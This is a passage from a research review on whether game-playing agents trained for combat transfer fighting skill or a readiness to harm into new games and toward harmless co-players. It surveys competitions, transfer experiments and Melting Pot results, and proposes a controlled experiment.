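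Some entries did perform consistently against different opponents. One entry, realikun, came first in every track, against hand-written teams, trained teams and other entries. The two other leading entries from the first stage also kept fairly steady positions. Together with V-MPO's results in King of the Hill, this is good evidence that a well-trained fighter can remain skilled against new opponents. The evidence about why is weaker, because the entries differed in many ways at once.

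### Cautious and aggressive fighters

The competitions also show that agents with similar scores can differ greatly in how much they fight. In the IJCAI competition, four entries finished with about 68.8 points each. One of them, zhangzhang, did well at defeating other players but had poor equipment, while another, kongkong, did well at equipment and gathering resources.

The trained opponents in the NeurIPS competition are a small example of how later training can change how readily agents attack. The organisers first rewarded agents for general skills such as attacking, gathering and escaping the fog, which produced the "reckless" team. They then trained this team with an additional reward to produce the "ruthless" team, which was still hostile but cooperated better. For the "coward" team, they started again from the first stage of training and added penalties. Its members avoided stronger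 characters and never attacked a more capable rival first, but they still shot at opponents that came towards them.

The coward team thus kept its ability to fight and became more selective about using it. Brown and Young's maze agents kept some of their earlier preferences after further training, which suggests that a reckless agent might have stayed reckless. Liu and colleagues describe the three styles without giving rates of attack, so it isn't known how completely the old behaviour disappeared. The penalties also applied in the game where the agents had learned to fight, so they don't show whether an agent would become more careful in a new game without being trained to.

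The top three entries in the NeurIPS competition had quite different styles. Realikun aimed to earn points by defeating others. Doublez avoided unnecessary fights, especially with powerful characters controlled by the game. Passerby earned more combat points than doublez, but it took more damage and survived less often. Entries evidently didn't need to attack readily to do well, and doing so could hurt them.

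Liu and colleagues think realikun benefited from its rivals' caution. Most entrants were trying to win the 10 points for surviving longest, so their agents avoided fights and were at a disadvantage when fighting became inevitable. If that is correct, realikun's success depended partly on who else had entered, and the same policy might do worse against 15 equally aggressive teams. Realikun also earned half a point for every final blow, so its record doesn't show whether it would attack a player that was worth no points.

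## Evidence from new maps and new games

The survey *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that a new map usually leaves a game's rules and controls unchanged, whereas a new mode can change its rewards, its opponents or the effects of an action. Giving an agent a new task in the same body is a bigger change, and moving it to a different game is the biggest. Agents trained to fight can keep much of their skill after small changes, and some can hit targets in games they never practised. But nearly all of these tests reward the agent for attacking or instruct it to attack, so they provide much more evidence about its skill than about its readiness to attack.

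### Chasing on unfamiliar maps

The laser-tag agents in *MAESTRO* did well on unfamiliar maps, but they also faced unfamiliar opponents at the same time. *Equilibrium Policy Generalization* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) made the effect of the map easier to see by testing agents against an opponent that plays almost perfectly on every map.

In their game, two pursuers chase one evader around a network of places connected by roads. At each step, all three players either stay put or move to a neighbouring place, and the pursuers win when one of them is next to the evader. Lu and colleagues calculate the best moves by working backwards from the positions in which the pursuers have already won. If D(p, e) is the number of steps to a capture when the pursuers are at p and the evader is at e, then

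D(p, e) = 1 + min over p′ of max over e′ of D(p′, e′)

where p′ and e′ are the positions that each side can reach in one step. For example, suppose the pursuers have two possible moves. After one, the evader can hold out for 4 more steps, and after the other, for 6. They choose the move that leaves 4, so D is 5.

This calculation is slow and has to start again whenever the map changes. Lu and colleagues therefore trained a network on 76 computer-generated dungeon maps, each in a small and a large version. The network practised against the calculated evader, and a second training signal pushed it towards the moves that the calculated pursuers would make. They tested it without further training on ten new maps, most based on real streets, with 500 matches per map. The table compares it with the simple rule of always taking the shortest path towards the evader.

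| Map | Captures by trained pursuers | Captures by shortest-path rule |
|---|---|---|
| Grid | 100% | 100% |
| Scotland Yard board game | 99% | 17% |
| Downtown | 99% | 17% |
| Times Square | 98% | 14% |
| Hollywood Walk of Fame | 62% | 2% |
| Sagrada Familia | 66% | 4% |
| The Bund | 60% | 13% |
| Eiffel Tower | 97% | 81% |
| Big Ben | 91% | 13% |
| Sydney Opera House | 74% | 13% |

The trained pursuers caught the evader in 85% of matches on average, compared with 27% for pursuers following the rule. Perfect pursuers would have caught it every time. Pursuers following the rule never stop chasing, so a stronger tendency to chase can't explain the difference. The trained pursuers had evidently learned something about cutting off an escape that also worked on unfamiliar streets.

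The network performs well on unseen maps partly because of how Lu and colleagues described the maps to it. For every place, the network receives the shortest distance to each player. Unlike a coordinate, a distance of three steps means the same thing on every map. When they replaced the distances with coordinates and markers for the players, performance on unseen maps fell sharply.

Lu and colleagues also looked for hidden weaknesses, much as Gleave and colleagues had done with simulated robots. On each test map, they trained a new evader against the fixed pursuers for up to 20,000 matches. The pursuers still caught these evaders in 86.5% of matches on average, so they found no dramatic weakness. But they say that such evaders were hard to train, and a better search might reveal one.

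In a version with five pursuers and eight exits, the network scored 0.637 on the grid and 0.652 on the Scotland Yard map, again without having trained on either map. Three competing methods had trained on those maps. After ten minutes of further training with PSRO, which trains against a mixture of opponents, only one of the three matched the network, and only on the Scotland Yard map.

This is strong evidence that pursuit skills can transfer to a new map. Both sides could see everything, though, so the pursuers never had to search for a hidden opponent. Their only task was to catch the evader, so the experiment couldn't test whether they would chase someone they had no reason to catch.

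### The same shooting game with different rules

Atari's designers built many variants into their games to keep human players interested. Rusu, Flennerhag and colleagues (2022) used 72 of them in *Probing Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning without Task Engineering*, including 32 variants of *Space Invaders*. The player moves a cannon along the bottom of the screen and shoots at approaching aliens. The 32 variants are all the combinations of five optional changes: a wider cannon that is easier to hit, moving shields, zigzagging bombs, faster bombs and invisible aliens.

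Rusu and colleagues trained agents on the basic version of each game for 200 million steps and then tested them on the other versions without further training. For comparison, they trained specialists on every variant for the same number of steps:

relative score = 100% × score of the transferred agent / score of the specialist

The transferred agents did better than Rusu and colleagues had expected, but usually worse than the specialists. They did beat the specialists in some timed variants of *Breakout*, a game about knocking bricks out of a wall. The ball behaves as it does in the basic game, but the screen shows the time instead of the score. This result may be due more to the specialists' weakness than to transfer, because their scores in those variants were surprisingly low.

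Changes to *Space Invaders* that looked minor could greatly affect the transferred agents' scores. Widening the player's cannon had the strongest statistical effect of any single change, although the aliens stayed the same. Zigzagging bombs alone had no significant effect. The changes also interacted, so the combined effect of two wasn't the sum of their separate effects.

With the wider cannon, a lower score doesn't necessarily mean worse aim, because a player that gets hit sooner has less time to shoot. Its score can fall even if it shoots as well and as often as before. The statistical analysis used raw scores, so it can't fully distinguish a failure of transfer from a variant that is harder for everyone.

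Agents that had learned the basic game were then trained on a new variant for 10 million steps, a twentieth of the specialists' training. In most cases, they did better than agents trained from scratch on that variant for the same number of steps. The earlier training was therefore useful even where it wasn't enough by itself. But in every variant the only targets were aliens, and the goal was still to shoot them for points.

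### New tasks for the same body

A few older projects changed the task but kept the agent's body and controls. In 2017, Bansal and colleagues trained simulated wrestlers by self-play, then exposed them to wind without an opponent. The wrestlers stayed on their feet, although they had not encountered wind in training. They had learned to keep their balance when pushed by an opponent, and the same skill worked against wind.

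In 2019, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained hide-and-seek agents that learned to move boxes and ramps to hide from or reach their opponents. The researchers later fine-tuned the agents on tasks such as counting objects and building shelters. Training on hide-and-seek helped with some of these tasks but not others. None of the new tasks had an opponent, so they tested memory and object handling rather than pursuit.

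In XLand, a 2021 DeepMind project, agents trained on many computer-generated games with varied partners and opponents. The researchers tested them on games held out of training, including competitive ones such as capture the flag, which the agents could play to some extent without further training. Each agent received a description of its current goal, so competing in a new game could be a response to that goal rather than a habit from earlier contests.

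### How one network came to play many games

For a long time, researchers couldn't simply move an agent that had learned to fight in one game into a different game. Its network worked only with the inputs and controls of its own game, as did the networks of the laser-tag and Melting Pot agents.

Newer agents avoid this problem by looking at the screen and operating a keyboard and mouse, as human players do. *Game-TARS* (2025), from the technology company ByteDance, describes an agent whose three basic physical actions are moving the mouse by a certain distance, clicking a button and pressing keys. The agent is a *vision-language-action model*, which takes in images and written instructions and outputs controls. In principle, the same network can play any game that runs on an ordinary computer.

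The ByteDance researchers found that flexible keyboard-and-mouse control worked less well than controls designed around the items on the screen when there was little training data, but it improved as they added more. After the agent had also trained on a large amount of material from other games, its success rate in *Minecraft* rose from 42% to 65%, which suggests that practice in one game can help in another.

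The ability to use the controls may be most of what carries over to new games. In their survey, Luo and colleagues describe a study that tested 120 combinations of gameplay amount, game diversity and model size. Early in training, practice helped across a wide range of games, but later it helped only in the training games and similar ones. Luo and colleagues interpret this to mean that skill with the interface transfers more broadly than knowledge of a particular world.

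Most of these models also learn to attack in a different way from the laser-tag agents. They imitate recorded play, a method called *behaviour cloning*. If o is the picture on the screen, g is the instruction and a* is the recorded player's action, training reduces

loss = −average of log π(a* | g, o)

The loss is small when the model gives a high probability to what the player did. If players fired in 95 out of 100 similar scenes, the loss is lowest when the model gives firing a 95% probability. The formula doesn't include reward. A laser-tag agent learns to fire because hits earned points, while an imitator learns to fire because the player it copies fired in similar scenes. The imitator could learn to shoot at harmless characters because players in the recordings did so, even if that lost them points.

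### From one shooter to six other games

*3A-VLA* (2026) is one of the most direct tests of combat in new games. Researchers at Tencent and Zhejiang University trained a model on combat in *Game for Peace*, a multiplayer shooter, and tested it in six games it had not been trained on.

The model learned from recorded play, with two additional exercises:

1. Another model reduced each written instruction to a few keywords, such as "waypoint" and "safezone".
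2. An image-recognition program divided the screen into 8 × 8 squares and labelled each one with up to two of five categories: person, vehicle, cover, item and other. People took priority, so that a small figure in the distance would not get lost.
3. The model learned to predict the keywords and labels along with the player's actions.
4. A small extra network gave each recorded example a weight, based on how the keywords related to the labels.

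In a batch of B examples, example i gets the weight

wᵢ = B × exp(qᵢ) / Σ exp(qⱼ)

where qᵢ is the score from the extra network. The weights always average 1. With two examples that score 1 and 0, the weights are about 1.46 and 0.54, so the model learns more from the example with the higher score. During play, it outputs only actions.

A trial counted as successful if the model hit a moving target at least once. The table gives the percentage of successful trials for 3A-VLA and for two simpler models trained on the same combat recordings. One learned only the actions, and the other also learned written reasoning and descriptions of the screen.

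| Game | Actions only | With reasoning and descriptions | 3A-VLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Valorant* | 27.1% | 35.1% | 42.9% |
| *Counter-Strike 2* | 18.6% | 28.3% | 40.7% |
| *Grand Theft Auto V* | 15.7% | 26.0% | 38.6% |
| *Minecraft* | 8.6% | 17.7% | 25.7% |
| *Mount & Blade* | 8.6% | 16.1% | 24.3% |
| *Elden Ring* | 7.1% | 13.2% | 21.4% |

All three models did best in *Valorant* and *Counter-Strike 2*, the two games most like the one they had trained on. They did worst in *Elden Ring*, a fantasy game where much of the fighting uses swords and magic. We would expect this pattern if the models relied on recognising familiar situations, which are rarer in less similar games. But the training method also made a large difference. In *Elden Ring* and *Minecraft*, 3A-VLA hit a target about three times as often as the model that had learned only actions.

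Hitting a target once is a lenient test. 3A-VLA defeated its target in only 10.6% to 21.4% of trials, depending on the game; the paper does not give separate figures for each game. Its advantage over other methods can be small. In *Valorant*, the competing model Open-P2P, which the researchers had adapted using the same recordings, hit its target at least once in 39.4% of trials.

This may not be a transfer of combat skill, for two reasons. First, the researchers acknowledge that they can't rule out that the underlying vision-language model had already seen the six games in its original training, which seems quite likely for such popular games. Second, the comparison lacks a version of the model without combat training, so we don't know how often the model would have hit something without it.

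### Which kind of practice makes an agent shoot

Later in 2026, Liu, Wu and colleagues tested the role of combat practice directly in *From Game Generation to Game Playing*. They trained a model called Script2Play without recording any human players. An AI coding agent wrote small practice games and a scripted teacher for each one. The teacher could read the exact position of every object but had to play with a keyboard and mouse. The model then learned to imitate the teacher's successful attempts from the screen alone.

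To find out which skills transfer, Liu and colleagues trained seven versions of the model, one on each possible combination of three kinds of practice: 20.5 hours of combat, 12.3 hours of traversal (running and jumping through obstacle courses) and 15.8 hours of dodging. They tested each version ten times in three unfamiliar games that ran on different software. Monster Shoot requires shooting, Obstacle Run3D requires traversal and Last Stand requires dodging.

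| Practice | Monster Shoot | Obstacle Run3D | Last Stand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combat | 0.722 | 0.066 | 0.108 |
| Traversal | 0.000 | 0.215 | 0.139 |
| Dodging | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.744 |
| Combat and traversal | 0.985 | 0.370 | 0.118 |
| Combat and dodging | 0.991 | 0.014 | 0.812 |
| Traversal and dodging | 0.000 | 0.233 | 0.427 |
| All three | 0.969 | 0.288 | 0.428 |
| None (random play) | 0.008 | 0.000 | 0.088 |

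Every version without combat practice scored 0 in the shooting game, slightly below random play, so general familiarity with games, keyboards and instructions was evidently not enough. All versions with combat practice scored at least 0.722, although they had never seen the game before. This is much better evidence of transferred combat skill than the test in six games, because this test included versions without combat practice for comparison.

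Adding another kind of practice to combat practice seemed to improve shooting further, from 0.722 to more than 0.96. However, the score for combat practice alone is uncertain (95% confidence interval 0.468 to 0.976) because there were only ten attempts per game.

Adding traversal practice to dodging practice lowered the model's score in Last Stand from 0.744 to 0.427, because the model kept running forward and fell sooner. Less dodging practice can't explain the drop. Each kind of practice had an equal share of the training, so adding combat instead reduced the share of dodging just as much, yet the score rose slightly to 0.812. The model had carried the habit of running forward from one kind of game into another, where it lowered the score.

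The result shows that imitation can produce the kind of habit that would be worrying in a fighter, although running forward isn't itself aggression. Combat practice had no such harmful effect here, but this is weak evidence against a general habit of attacking, because the model could fire needlessly without lowering its score in a dodging game.

Combat practice doesn't always transfer to a new game. Liu and colleagues trained a separate model on 26.9 hours of *Minecraft* alone, including 2.9 hours of fighting. It succeeded in 49% of the combat tasks in *Minecraft* but scored 0 in Monster Shoot. Its base model differs from Script2Play's, so the comparison between them isn't exact. A few hours of fighting in one visual style may have taught it too little about shooting in another.

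More gameplay doesn't necessarily solve the problem. NitroGen, a model trained on 40,000 hours of human play, scored 0.014 in Monster Shoot, hardly better than random. The full version of Script2Play, with 150.3 hours of practice, scored 0.972. But NitroGen doesn't take written instructions, so its low score may be due to not being told the task rather than an inability to shoot.

### Two agents in *Doom*

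The shooter *Doom* allows a comparison between this small, targeted practice programme and a very broad one. The *Game-TARS* agent trained on about 20,000 hours of gameplay from more than 500 games. Neither it nor Script2Play had trained on the *Doom* maps in the test. Liu and colleagues report these average rewards over 50 matches per map, with the general-purpose model GPT-5 for comparison.

| Map | Game-TARS | Script2Play | GPT-5 |
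|---|---|---|---|
| Battle 1 | 18.87 | 17.00 | 12.59 |
| Battle 2 | 10.04 | 4.08 | 8.99 |
| Defend the Line | 15.24 | 22.94 | 10.24 |
| Defend the Center | 14.00 | 7.66 | 13.46 |
| Average | 14.54 | 12.92 | 11.32 |

Script2Play did better than Game-TARS when defending a line but much worse on two of the other maps. In the Battle maps, a player also has to find ammunition and health supplies, but Script2Play receives only the current picture, so it can't keep track of where it has already looked. A similar problem may explain its low score in Defend the Center, where monsters approach from all sides and most are out of view at any moment, though it could probably aim well enough at those in view.

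*Doom* was also a familiar kind of task for Script2Play, although the software and graphics were new. Script2Play's practice games included two called Line defense and Center defense, and Liu and colleagues had chosen the practice partly by looking at the tasks in public tests. Game-TARS had practised so many games that they may well have included other shooters. GPT-5's result suggests that a model can also get a fair score without being built specifically for games.

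The ByteDance researchers report that their agent looked around corners, dodged projectiles and switched targets as the situation changed. These are signs of flexible fighting, but they come from watching selected matches. Separately, the researchers varied how often the agent reasoned in words before acting. It scored 13.2 in *Doom* without reasoning and 7.2 when it reasoned at every step. Reasoning slowed the agent down, and the agent sometimes stopped because it wrongly concluded that it had already reached its goal.

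A model that hits almost everything in Monster Shoot may shoot poorly in real time, because the game pauses while the model chooses its next action. Luo and colleagues describe a comparison on four sets of games in which GPT-5.6 Sol's average score fell by 34.5 points, to 17.6, when the games kept running while it chose. A smaller model trained for games lost only 4.4 points.

### Attacking because of an instruction

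These experiments show that aiming and hitting can transfer to a new game if the practice was suitable. They provide much less evidence about readiness to attack, because the agents usually had instructions to fight. In *Doom*, for example, the instruction was to kill enemies, so an agent that shot at monsters was following it.

Even under such an instruction, a hit rate depends on both a model's readiness to attack and its skill, as a count of wins does. 3A-VLA's 42.9% in *Valorant* could mean that it attacked in every trial and hit the target in 42.9% of them, or that it attacked in half of the trials and hit the target in 85.8% of those. The published figures don't distinguish between these cases. Even a high attack rate would mostly show that the model follows instructions.

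*3A-VLA* includes one test that comes closer to separating instructions from habits. The model was placed in the same *Minecraft* scene with two opposing instructions. In scenes with an enemy, it carried out both instructions in 17.8% of trials, compared with 5.1% when the instructions were random, so the instructions made some difference to its behavior. In the other 82.2% of trials, it failed at least one instruction, but the paper doesn't report how. It may have attacked when it should have done something else, or been unable to attack when it should have.

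One of the five labels for the screen in the model's training data was "person", and the labels didn't separate enemies from teammates or bystanders. The model could still learn the difference from the recorded actions, since players don't normally shoot their teammates. But a new game may mark teammates in a way that didn't appear in the training data.

Script2Play's training was better in this respect because its games come in pairs with identical scenes but different instructions. In one pair, the model must shoot all the red targets in one version and all the blue ones in the other, and shooting the wrong colour counts as a failure. A model that fires at everything can't imitate the teacher well in both versions, so "attack whatever is near" no longer does as well in training as "attack what the task requires". This should make shooting depend more on the instruction, although Liu and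 colleagues don't report how often the model hit the wrong targets in new games.

We still can't learn from the coloured targets what the model would do if the instruction didn't mention shooting. Researchers could test this by asking it to walk to a door while a harmless character stands in view, and comparing it with a version that has practised only traversal. If the combat-trained version fired at 30 out of 100 such characters and the other at 1, the instruction couldn't explain the difference, and the combat practice would have made the model readier to attack.

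## Whether trained fighters harm players who pose no threat

An agent with general fighting skill and an agent with a general readiness to harm will both attack a rival worth a point. If they meet a harmless player whose removal earns nothing, the agent that is ready to harm should still fire, while the merely skilled agent has no particular reason to. An indifferent agent might also fire occasionally, since it loses nothing by doing so, so the useful comparison is with similar agents that never learned to fight.

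An agent's score isn't enough to show whether it harms players who pose no threat. If attacks don't affect the score, shooting a hundred harmless players leaves it unchanged. If attacks lose points, the agent can make up the loss through skill elsewhere. For example, if each apple is worth 1 point and each bystander shot loses 1 point, an agent that collects 100 apples and shoots no one finishes with 100 points, and so does an agent that collects 110 apples and shoots ten bystanders.

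### How the other players fare

One alternative is to look at what happens to everyone else. In 2021, Leibo and colleagues proposed two secondary measures for Melting Pot that cover the background players, the strangers whom the agents under test meet. They suggested that effects on these players might indicate how trained agents would affect people. One measure is the background players' average return. The other is how equally they share it:

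Q = 1 − Σᵢ Σⱼ |rᵢ⁺ − rⱼ⁺| / (2m Σᵢ rᵢ⁺)

Here m is the number of background players, and rᵢ⁺ is player i's return, with negative returns counted as zero. If four players earn 10 points each, all the differences are zero and Q is 1. If two earn 20 each and the other two earn nothing, the differences add up to 160 and Q is 1 − 160/320 = 0.5. The paper gives Q as 0 when only one player earns anything, but the formula gives 1/m, which is 0.25 with four players.

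Neither measure is enough by itself. If an agent attacked all four players equally and cut each one's return from 10 to 2, Q would stay at 1.

Background players earned more on average alongside agents trained on shared reward than alongside selfish agents, except in the chemistry and cooking games, where the shared-reward agents hadn't learned the task and so made poor partners. The shared-reward agents usually didn't make the background players' returns less equal. Returns did become slightly less equal in Chicken, probably because only some background players found a cooperative partner to exploit.

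This is evidence that training can change how much an agent benefits or harms strangers, but it isn't evidence about attacks. Without firing, an agent can lower its neighbours' rewards by eating apples they wanted, or raise those rewards by letting its neighbours exploit it.

Leibo and colleagues also left out all zero-sum games, because any gain for the tested agents in those games is a loss for the other players. This removed the purest combat games, including Capture the Flag. They also left out tests in which these agents outnumbered the background players, because there were too few background players to average over. The published results therefore don't cover a group of trained fighters meeting a single unfamiliar player.

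Researchers could fairly easily count attacks directly, because Melting Pot's games already generate an event when one player zaps another. The event can depend on who the players are and where they stand. Leibo and colleagues used such events to train background players. The same events could be used to count how often an agent attacks each kind of stranger, though researchers would still have to divide each count by the number of opportunities to attack.

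### Peaceful players who are worth attacking

Even a perfect count would be misleading if the peaceful players caused harm. In the Commons Harvest games, for example, a greedy visitor can permanently destroy a patch of apples, because an eaten apple grows back only if other apples remain within 2 squares of it. With three or more apples nearby, it has a 2.5% chance of returning at each step, so the average wait is 40 steps. With only one nearby, the chance is 0.1% and the average wait is 1,000 steps.

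In the version called Partnership, the apples grow in a room with two entrances, so two players have to guard it together. A player that gets zapped reappears outside. Agapiou and colleagues describe several groups of strangers for this game. In one scenario, a trained agent joins six aggressive players who zap readily but leave enough apples to regrow. Firing at them is at least partly self-defence. In another, two trained agents start inside the room and five pacifists join them. The pacifists never fire, but they overharvest if they get in, so the trained agents need to keep them out.

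Zapping is an obvious way for an agent to protect its food supply. For a similar scenario on an open map, Agapiou and colleagues recommend zapping pacifists who come too close to a patch. An agent that shoots pacifists may therefore be protecting its food, and a high score would not show that it had held back from shooting them.

Other games have the same problem. The background players in the 2021 version of Territory: Open rarely fire. But Leibo and colleagues say that when one of them joins a group of trained agents, the right response is "often to zap it early in the episode", so that it can't disrupt how the others divide the walls. They also recommend zapping a visitor in Allelopathic Harvest, a game in which players plant and eat berries, if it keeps replanting berries in a colour the residents don't want.

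Territory also comes closest to including a harmless stranger, because in some of the 2022 scenarios one or more background players do nothing. An idle player never claims a wall, so the others can take its share whether or not they shoot it. Shooting it therefore probably makes little difference to their return, apart from the time it takes, although Agapiou and colleagues point out that the others can easily remove an idle player and then divide the walls among four players instead of five. A few wasted shots would hardly change return, the suite's main measure, but a count of hits on the idle player would be informative. That count would need careful interpretation, because an agent can't know at the start that the player will stay idle.

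The pacifists on the open map learned not to fire because training subtracted points whenever they did. They still don't fire in the test, which has no such penalty. Similarly, a penalty taught the background players that make good partners in Partnership not to cross the middle of the room, and they keep to their own side after it is gone. Restraint can therefore outlast the incentive that produced it, at least in the same game and when the agent can no longer learn. Readiness to attack might also outlast its incentive.

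### Scarcity and aim in Gathering

Leibo and colleagues already measured aggression separately from reward in their 2017 study of Gathering. They trained pairs of agents for 40 million steps, varying how quickly apples grew back and how long a tagged player stayed out. Agents fired more where apples were scarcer or where a tag removed the rival for longer. These differences appeared early in training and mostly persisted. When the firing rate changed later, it almost always rose.

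They compared Gathering with Wolfpack, in which two wolves chase a prey. When one wolf touches the prey, every wolf close by gets a reward, and the reward is larger if both are there. Their measure of uncooperative behaviour was

lone hunting = 2 − average number of wolves present at a capture

which is 0 if the wolves always hunt together and 1 if they always hunt alone. Hunting alone isn't aggression towards the other wolf, and the wolves attack the prey in either case. The comparison is useful because changes to the agents themselves had different effects in the two games.

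| Change to the agents | Firing in Gathering | Lone hunting in Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|
| Future rewards count for more | Increases | Increases |
| Larger store of past experience to learn from | Decreases | Decreases |
| Larger network | Increases | Decreases |

Leibo and colleagues attribute the effect of network size to how hard each behaviour is to learn. Collecting apples hardly depends on what the rival does, whereas tagging requires aiming at a moving player, which a larger network learns more easily. In Wolfpack, coordinating with a partner is the harder skill. The effect of stored experience in Gathering has a similar explanation, since extra practice helped agents more with dodging the beam than with aiming it.

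A larger network seems to have made agents better at whatever was difficult, which in Gathering was hitting the rival. It didn't make them more hostile in general.

Leibo and colleagues trained new agents for each condition, so their experiment shows that incentives shape aggression but not whether aggression transfers. An agent that learned to shoot when apples were scarce might or might not keep shooting when they became plentiful.

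Leibo and colleagues came close to testing this when they matched aggressive agents from the harshest conditions and peaceful agents from the mildest against each other in Gathering, at different levels of scarcity and removal time. They used the rewards to work out what kind of dilemma each version of the game posed. Most of the dilemmas they found were Prisoner's Dilemmas, in which the aggressive policy earned more whether the opponent was aggressive or peaceful. The aggressive agents presumably kept tagging at least some opponents from other training runs, or they wouldn't have had this advantage. But the paper gives only the rewards from these matches, not the number of shots, which would have shown whether agents that had learned under scarcity still fired when there was plenty for everyone.

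### Experiments that record attacks

Two searches of arXiv, an archive of research papers, found no study that recorded how often agents attacked after moving to a new game or meeting new co-players. Neither search covered the wider web, so such a study may exist. The closest results are for agents observed in their training conditions.

*The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments* (2025) describes a simulated world of 256 × 256 squares in which agents eat, move and attack each other. The researchers recorded attacks per agent and kills per attack, which roughly separates how often agents attack from how effective their attacks are. At full damage, one attack killed any agent within reach. When the researchers halved the damage, both figures fell considerably and the population grew. Halving the damage again made little difference.

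Agents should meet more often when more of them share the same space, so attacks per meeting probably fell even more than attacks per agent. As in Gathering, agents attacked less when attacking was less useful.

*Multi-Agent Interplay in a Competitive Survival Environment* (Fanti, 2023), a small project, comes closer to the case where an attack earns nothing. Two agents moved around a room, collected healing items and tried to stay inside a shrinking safe zone. Each could strike the other at close range. In one version, an agent earned 1 point for every step it survived and nothing for killing the other, and the match continued until both were dead. The agents didn't go looking for each other, but they almost always attacked when the other came within reach.

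In two other versions, the match ended as soon as one agent died, so killing the opponent also stopped the survivor from earning points. The agents in these versions learned not to strike each other. In one version, they struck constantly when the opponent was out of reach and almost stopped when it came within reach, so a raw count of attacks would have made them look very aggressive.

Agents killed more often when a killing earned nothing than when it earned 100 points. In the 100-point version, a killing also ended the match. Fanti suggests that agents could do better by surviving longer before killing.

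These results fit the idea that agents may attack by default when nothing discourages them, and that they can learn restraint even when attacking harms them only indirectly. But even when attacks earned nothing, killing the other agent could help the attacker survive, because that agent could strike back and competed for the healing items. Fanti also judged the agents' behaviour by watching matches and didn't report rates of attack. The agents never moved to a new game, so the results don't show whether earlier fighting would have made them attack more.

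### A test of readiness to attack

The missing experiment would compare two groups of agents with the same network, available actions and amount of training. The fighters would learn laser tag against other players, while the control group would use the same beam to hit moving targets that aren't players. Both groups would then enter an unfamiliar apple-gathering game with the same screen format, where they would meet either players that never fire or hostile players that do.

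The researchers also need to control what an attack is worth. The relevant quantity is the difference between the returns with and without it:

Δ = E[return | attack] − E[return | no attack]

They could estimate Δ by saving the game when a player comes into range and replaying it many times, forcing the agent to attack in half of the replays. Suppose the agent then collects an average of 12 apples if it attacks and 10 if it doesn't. Δ is 2, so attacking benefits the agent. A penalty of 2 points per attack would make attacking neutral, and a penalty of 4 would make it worse than not attacking. Without a penalty, attacks on hostile players would rarely be neutral, because removing a player that shoots is useful.

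Both groups would then practise briefly in the new game so they could learn what attacks are worth there. The table gives invented results after this practice, as the percentage of opportunities to attack that an agent takes. The last three columns show the results expected for the fighters under each view.

| Co-player | Effect on the attacker's return | Controls | Narrow tactics | General fighting skill | General readiness to harm |
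|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peaceful | Gain | 50% | 50% | 80% | 90% |
| Peaceful | None | 10% | 10% | 10% | 60% |
| Peaceful | Loss | 5% | 5% | 5% | 40% |
| Hostile | Gain | 60% | 60% | 85% | 95% |
| Hostile | None | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65% |
| Hostile | Loss | 5% | 5% | 5% | 45% |

When attacks earn points, the skill view and the readiness view predict nearly the same behaviour. Most published tests reward attacks, so their results can't show which view is right. The predictions differ much more when an attack earns nothing or loses points, whether the co-player is peaceful or hostile.

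In the neutral condition, attacks don't affect the reward, so the agent gets no training signal to stop and its earlier tendency to attack could last indefinitely. In the costly condition, attacks lower the reward and the agent should eventually learn to stop, so the interesting result is how long that takes. If fighters needed 10,000 encounters to reach the controls' attack rate of 5% and beginners needed only 1,000, the earlier training would have left a habit that was hard to unlearn.

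The results might not match any column. Fighters could leave peaceful players alone but attack hostile ones even at a loss, which would suggest excessive retaliation. Macé and colleagues' comparison with human behaviour makes this more likely than indiscriminate attacks. Fighters could also attack less than the controls, perhaps because laser tag taught them to wait for a clear shot. That would be evidence against the idea that competition makes agents more prone to harm others in general.

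The experiment should also record hits per attack, which would show whether fighting skill had transferred even if readiness to attack hadn't.

### What else could explain the attacks

Controls that never learned to aim would look peaceful because they couldn't line up a shot. Training them on moving targets reduces this problem, but they may then learn to shoot at anything that moves. A third group that has only collected apples would help. If fighters attack harmless players in 60% of opportunities, target shooters in 55% and apple collectors in 10%, the likely cause is practice with the beam rather than competition with other players.

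Another option is to measure harm that doesn't require aiming. Agapiou and colleagues describe a game called Coins, in which a player gets 1 point for any coin it takes, but its partner loses 2 points if the coin is in the partner's colour. When a coin of each colour is equally far away, a selfish agent has no immediate reason to prefer either. An agent that took its partner's coin in 90 out of 100 such cases would be choosing the more harmful option for no extra immediate gain. Some of the scripted players in Melting Pot do something similar as punishment. After their partner has taken too many of their coins, they go after the partner's coins for a while, even if this lowers their own score.

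Random firing can also look like aggression. By the end of training, Leibo and colleagues' agents in Gathering still took a random action on 10% of steps. With eight actions to choose from, this alone would produce about 12 shots in a match of 1,000 steps. Fanti's agents show that firing can even be most frequent when nobody is there. A better measure would therefore subtract the firing rate when no player is in range:

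excess = attack rate with a player in range − firing rate with nobody in range

If an agent fires on 30% of steps with a player in range and 28% with nobody in range, the excess is only 2 percentage points. The agent fires almost regardless of whether a player is there, although it may still hit a bystander.

It is harder to tell whether an agent has recognised the new situation. A fighter may shoot a peaceful apple-picker because the picker looks like an old rival, which would fit the view that learned attacks are narrow tactics. Researchers could test this by changing the peaceful players' shape and colour. If the attack rate then fell from, say, 60% to 10%, the fighters had probably learned to fire at a particular image. If it did not change, they had learned something more general.

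Even then, an agent might attack as a precaution, because it can't be sure that a peaceful player will stay peaceful. But an agent that keeps its distance from hostile players and walks right up to peaceful ones can evidently tell them apart. If it still shoots the peaceful ones, neither confusion nor fear is a good explanation.

Finally, the experiment would need many separately trained agents, because chance in training can determine which rule a network learns. Ten thousand encounters with one fighter would show precisely how that fighter behaves, but not what competitive training usually produces. An average across fighters can also mislead. If five of ten fighters attacked harmless players in 80% of opportunities and the other five never did, the average would be 40%, even though no fighter attacked at that rate.

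## Whether agents built on language models differ

An agent built on a language model could carry aggression into a new game more easily than a laser-tag agent, because it doesn't need new inputs or controls. A program can describe any scene in words, list the available actions and carry out the one the model picks. The same network that learned to fire in one game chooses the actions in the next, and also answers questions and writes code.

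A language model has also been trained on a great deal of text about harm and rivalry before its first game. Stories about ruthless people show them harming others in many ways, so the model, unlike a small network, may already associate tagging rivals with other kinds of harm. Rewarding one kind could then make the model more ruthless in general. But the training text also describes boxers who are gentle outside the ring, so the model could instead learn to be aggressive only in the game.

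### Narrow training with wide effects

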